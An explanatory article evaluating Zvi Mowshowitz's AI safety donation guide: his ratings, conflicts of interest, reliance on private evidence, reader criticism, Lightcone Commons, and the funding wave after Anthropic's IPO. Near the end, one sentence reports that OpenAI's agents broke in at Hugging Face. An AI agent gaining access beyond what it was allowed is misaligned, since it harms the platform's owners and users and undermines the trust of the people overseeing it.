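Mowshowitz's verdicts are even harder to test against policy results, because several groups can claim the same success. He credits The Future Society, AI Standards Lab and CeSIA, a French group, with contributions to the EU's code of practice. He gives the first two high confidence and CeSIA low confidence, even though the code includes some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word. He also praises the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode for their work on SB 1047, which did not become law. In both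 cases he is judging more than the final result, so the result can't prove him right or wrong.

A fair test of Mowshowitz's verdicts would compare the groups he recommended with similar ones he rejected. Readers can't make that comparison from the guide, because he doesn't say which organizations he examined and left out.

### The 2026 update and Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Mowshowitz was still planning a third edition. He had just finished another SFF round, in which recommenders faced more than 200 applications after an initial filter. SFF expected each recommender to spend 30 hours. The opportunities were much better than before, but he thought the process was breaking down under the number of applications. On December 1, he wrote that he had not had time to update the guide.

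Mowshowitz's update begins with a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, then turns to his other philanthropic work and top picks, with a focus on Lightcone Commons. Balsa received $280,000 in 2025, an unusually large sum, and used it to hire a full-time maritime policy analyst in Washington.

Balsa also has new evidence on the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for ships built in the United States and owned and crewed by Americans. In March 2026, after war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the US government waived the law for petroleum products. Balsa had tracked all 93 ships that qualify under the act for two months in late 2025, so it could compare the two periods. It found that the American ships remained fully in use while dozens of foreign tankers joined the trade. This suggests that foreign competition did not take work from American ships, although the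 result might differ when oil supplies are not disrupted.

The letter also quotes an estimate by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving. The funder expects its global health and wellbeing grants to produce at least $1,000 of benefit, by its own measure, for every dollar it spends. Matthews calculates that it would therefore pay $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing the Jones Act ten years early. This values early repeal at about $170 billion:

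$1.7 million × 1,000 ÷ 0.01 = $170 billion

By the same standard, the $650,000 Balsa is asking for would be worth spending if it raised the chance of early repeal by about 0.4 percentage points. It is harder to say whether Balsa can do that, and people have been trying to repeal the act for a century.

Lightcone Commons, the platform that Oliver Habryka launched in July, is closer to the guide's main purpose. It adapts the S-process by replacing SFF's recommenders with evaluators such as Mowshowitz. Funders can follow these evaluators, rank projects themselves, or do both. According to Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, funders who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round.

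Suppose one funder has $3 million and wants to give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000, because only that funder wants the project to get more than $100,000. Each funder pays $75,000 in total, plus fees of 5 percent.

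Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the first round's grants are now decided.

Mowshowitz supports the platform because he expects new donors from AI companies to give badly on their own. They might choose only safe, easily explained projects or take years to give the money away. He also likes that he can ignore applications outside his main interests, which SFF does not allow. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money funders direct through them, so if funders direct $2 million through him, he would earn $40,000.

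The platform does not replace the guide for most readers, because its evaluators share their assessments with participating funders, who are large donors. The November 2025 edition is still the latest full set of Mowshowitz's verdicts available to someone giving $500.

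## How far can a donor rely on the guide, and how was it received?

A donor who follows the guide relies on one person's contacts, loyalties and private information. Mowshowitz discloses most of this, usually in the entry itself, but readers can't tell from a disclosure how much a friendship changed his verdict.

### His ties to organizations in the guide

Mowshowitz has a clear connection to at least seven of the 83 entries in the second edition. He runs Balsa Research and his own blog, and lists both first. He sits on the board of CFAR, which teaches rationality skills. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a site that carries his writing. The Good Ancestor Foundation, which prepares for disasters such as nuclear war and solar flares, helps channel his funding. He also makes grants through Manifund and is a recommender for SFF, both listed as regranters.

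He gives high confidence to six of these seven organizations, all except Manifund, and to 32 of the other 76 entries (42 percent). Favoritism could explain the gap, but so could his definition of confidence, which partly depends on how much he knows about an organization, and he knows these seven best. Either way, a donor learns less than usual from the rating for these organizations, and his reasons matter more.

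Those reasons vary in quality. Balsa's case rests on a public law and published research, so a donor can treat the entry as a fundraising pitch and judge it without trusting Mowshowitz. He says he doesn't intend to take pay from Balsa unless donors give much more than they have so far and understand that he might. He also says his blog doesn't need money.

CFAR is harder to judge from outside. It ran no workshops for many years, partly because of safety concerns, and is now trying to revive them. Mowshowitz says he joined the board because he thinks CFAR is worth his time, which shows he is sincere but gives an outsider little evidence. Anna Salamon leads both CFAR and the Bramble Center, a spin-off that he also rates high. In the Bramble entry, he mentions that he knows the people involved but not that he sits on CFAR's board. Someone considering a large gift to either could first attend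 a workshop or talk to people who have.

The Good Ancestor entry has the weakest argument of the seven. Mowshowitz writes that one way he knows the foundation makes good decisions is that it keeps helping to fund his work, and then warns readers about the conflict of interest. A donor would do better to ignore that point and ask about the projects. For example, the foundation planned to launch the first satellite of an emergency communications system in June and can now tell donors what happened.

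His role at Manifund involves much less money. It gave him a $50,000 budget for grants, took back $50,000 and later added $20,000. In his entry on Manifund, he invites readers to add to this budget, which he can grant to others but can't withdraw.

Lightcone matters most, because it is Mowshowitz's first choice and he thinks it could use tens of millions of dollars. He may have favored it earlier than he said. In the first edition, he called the AI Futures Project the most obviously fundable application of the 2024 round. In the second, a year later, he limited this claim to applications where he had no conflict of interest, so Lightcone could have ranked as high or higher.

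He has also since gained a financial tie to Lightcone Commons, which pays its evaluators, including him, a share of the money they direct. That is a reason for donors to give less weight to his 2026 praise of the platform. The guide's best outside evidence on Lightcone itself is the favorable view of Open Philanthropy's recommenders, but Mowshowitz is the source for that too. Donors can at least use LessWrong for free and decide what it is worth to them.

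### What it means when an organization is missing

Before publishing the first edition, Mowshowitz tried to contact everyone involved and promised a "purely positive post". He still offers to remove any organization that asks, for any reason, and he says several have asked to be left out. An organization can therefore have a lukewarm entry deleted without readers knowing.

The guide includes some criticism. Mowshowitz calls Pour Demain's work on EU policy "rather scattershot" and worries that such a small group is attempting far too much. But donors can't use the guide to identify organizations he thinks are wasteful or harmful, because it leaves them out.

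How much donors can infer from a group's absence from the guide depends on whether Mowshowitz looked at that group. He says most applicants in the 2024 SFF round did not make the first edition, even though they had already passed an earlier filter. Absence is therefore mild evidence that he was not impressed by a group that applied that year, or that he ran out of time, but it means almost nothing for a group that never applied. Donors can ask an organization whether it applied and whether it asked to be left out. They can also check SFF's published recommendations to see whether other recommenders supported a group that he omits.

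### Private evidence

Mowshowitz relies partly on private information for his high rating of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a regranter, as he does with the Effective Institutions Project, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Center for AI Safety. The fund's leaders told him about their future plans, and he says these make him more excited about it, but he won't share the details.

Policy work often depends on confidential conversations, so a guide that used only public evidence would probably undervalue groups that are good at them. But readers see only the favorable side of Mowshowitz's private evidence. When he hears something good in confidence, he can mention it in general terms, but if he hears something bad enough, he leaves the organization out.

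A donor giving $100,000 can ask for a private briefing or for the names of officials who have worked with the group, but one giving $500 can't expect that and has to treat the verdict as a reference from one well-connected person. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has also published an account of the achievements that the Effective Institutions Project can discuss. FAI's analysts publish their views on AI policy, so donors can at least decide whether they want those views to have more influence.

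### The advantage of being known

Mowshowitz answers "Oh, hell yes" to the question of whether his method creates an insider-outsider problem, and he doesn't know how to solve it within SFF's structure. He still encourages outsiders to apply, because applying takes so little effort compared with what they might receive. He also apologizes to those whose projects he might have funded if he'd had more time.

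Endorsements helped two organizations get into the guide, though Mowshowitz gives both low confidence. He lists the ILINA Program, which looks for AI safety talent in Africa, because he has a strong endorsement of its past work. He includes the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which hopes to find a mathematical basis for ethics, despite "plenty of signs that the whole thing is rather bonkers", because several people he trusts see something good in it. He probably would not have listed an equally strange project run by people he and his contacts didn't know.

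The people who vouch for projects also overlap with the people who run them. Cillian Crosson, who leads the Tarbell Center for AI journalism, used to work at Talos and is still on its board. In a field this small, three endorsements may all go back to the same conversation. Donors therefore need evidence from outside this circle, such as a group's published work or the opinion of someone who has used its research. If they know of a good group that the circle has missed, they have an advantage over Mowshowitz.

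### How readers responded

Readers of the first edition argued most about Orthogonal, one of the agent foundations groups that Mowshowitz rates highly. One reader supported the recommendation, vouched for the people there, and hoped to work for the group someday. Another had followed the group closely but lost interest after deciding that its members were extremely confused about basic mathematics and did not know what expected value was. Most theories of rational decision use expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so not knowing it would be a serious failing.

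The critic admitted that this impression was more than a year old. The supporter replied that Orthogonal had improved a lot, and compared its remaining oddities to private shorthand that makes its work hard for newcomers to follow. Neither gave an example that others could check, and the supporter had a personal interest. Mowshowitz kept the high rating a year later without addressing the complaint. A donor who can't read the mathematics should ask someone who can, preferably someone outside the group.

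Another reader questioned part of the case for rewarding Daniel Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo's costly departure from OpenAI also freed others there to speak. The reader asked whether, six months later, any of them had revealed anything important besides the existence of the agreements that had silenced them. This is a fair challenge to rewarding Kokotajlo for what his sacrifice achieved. His group's later success with *AI 2027* only partly answers it, because *AI 2027* is a forecast and not a disclosure about OpenAI.

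Readers also found mistakes. Mowshowitz had listed Kokotajlo's group, his strongest recommendation that year, under the wrong name and without a way to donate. He corrected the entry after a reader who wanted to donate couldn't find the group. Others pointed out that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, is a professor, not a doctoral student, and that the Center for Long Term Resilience is not part of Founders Pledge. These errors are minor, but they are a good reason to check names and payment details before sending money.

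Some people have used the guide as a directory. One reader who couldn't afford to give on this scale valued it as a glossary of who does what in the field. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, commenters have pointed donors to the guide and quoted its entries on donation advisers.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much the guide has led people to donate, or a charity appeal that shows its effect. MIRI raised $1.8 million from small donors in December 2025, a few weeks after Mowshowitz rated it highly, but it had also just published a widely read book, and SFF was matching donations. The timing of the gifts therefore doesn't show whether the guide prompted them. To find out, a charity would have to ask its donors what persuaded them.

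### A reviewer who chose differently

Another individual donor, who also publishes yearly reviews of AI risk charities on the Effective Altruism Forum, took almost the opposite approach in 2025. Mowshowitz covers groups with conflicting strategies and tells readers to pick the ones that fit their own views. The other donor started with one goal, a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, and looked for the groups most likely to advance it.

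The reviewer's first choice among groups that can receive tax-deductible gifts was PauseAI US, part of the movement that Mowshowitz's second edition leaves out. The choice rested partly on a review of protest research, which found fairly good evidence that large peaceful protests help a cause and much less evidence about small ones. The group's letter-writing campaigns to Congress also counted in its favor. Mowshowitz seldom uses such research and relies more on what he has seen of the people and their work.

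The two also differ about which groups to accept as allies. The other reviewer avoids groups that seem vague about existential risk, and worried that one lobbying group's language about rival nations could encourage an arms race. Mowshowitz supports FAI despite his disagreements with its analysts. The other reviewer also names groups when stating doubts about them, so readers learn more about why a group was not chosen.

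The guide and the reviewer agree on MIRI and on Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers. This is encouraging, but the reviewer trusts SFF more than any other grantmaker, so the two opinions are not fully independent. The reviewer also admits to being unqualified to evaluate policy organizations, but evaluates them anyway because there is no one they trust enough to delegate to. Reading both is most useful where they disagree, because a donor can see which assumption the choice depends on.

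### More money, but few people to direct it

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which made the money that Mowshowitz expected from employees of AI companies much more likely to arrive. At the offering price, the giving pledge by Anthropic's co-founders is worth $112 billion, according to the Associated Press. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the company's initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. It matches employees' gifts of equity with additional shares.

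Little of this money is available yet. Many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price could fall before then. The donors may also prefer other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That forecast covered all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

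Many grantmakers now worry more about spending money well than about finding it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would be about $17 million to $33 million each. Mowshowitz felt rushed in 2024 when about $1 million depended on his decisions.

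Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, sees a different shortage. In a podcast on funding and incubating projects, he says that when money is plentiful, organizations, projects, people and good ideas are scarce. Both shortages existed before the boom. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a lack of grantmakers had limited its technical safety grants. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

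If Hazell is right, many new donors may follow the same few people, which makes quick verdicts from an experienced evaluator more valuable and mistakes in them more harmful. A list of existing organizations solves less of the problem if Chen is right, since someone has to start the missing ones.

The new money also creates a conflict of interest that no entry in the guide discloses. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A watchdog whose donors hold Anthropic shares may stay honest, but it has more to lose if Anthropic does badly. Mowshowitz thinks the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would especially benefit from donors outside the field's usual funders.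 Small donors with no stake in an AI company can give such groups some independence, even if their gifts are tiny compared with the new money.
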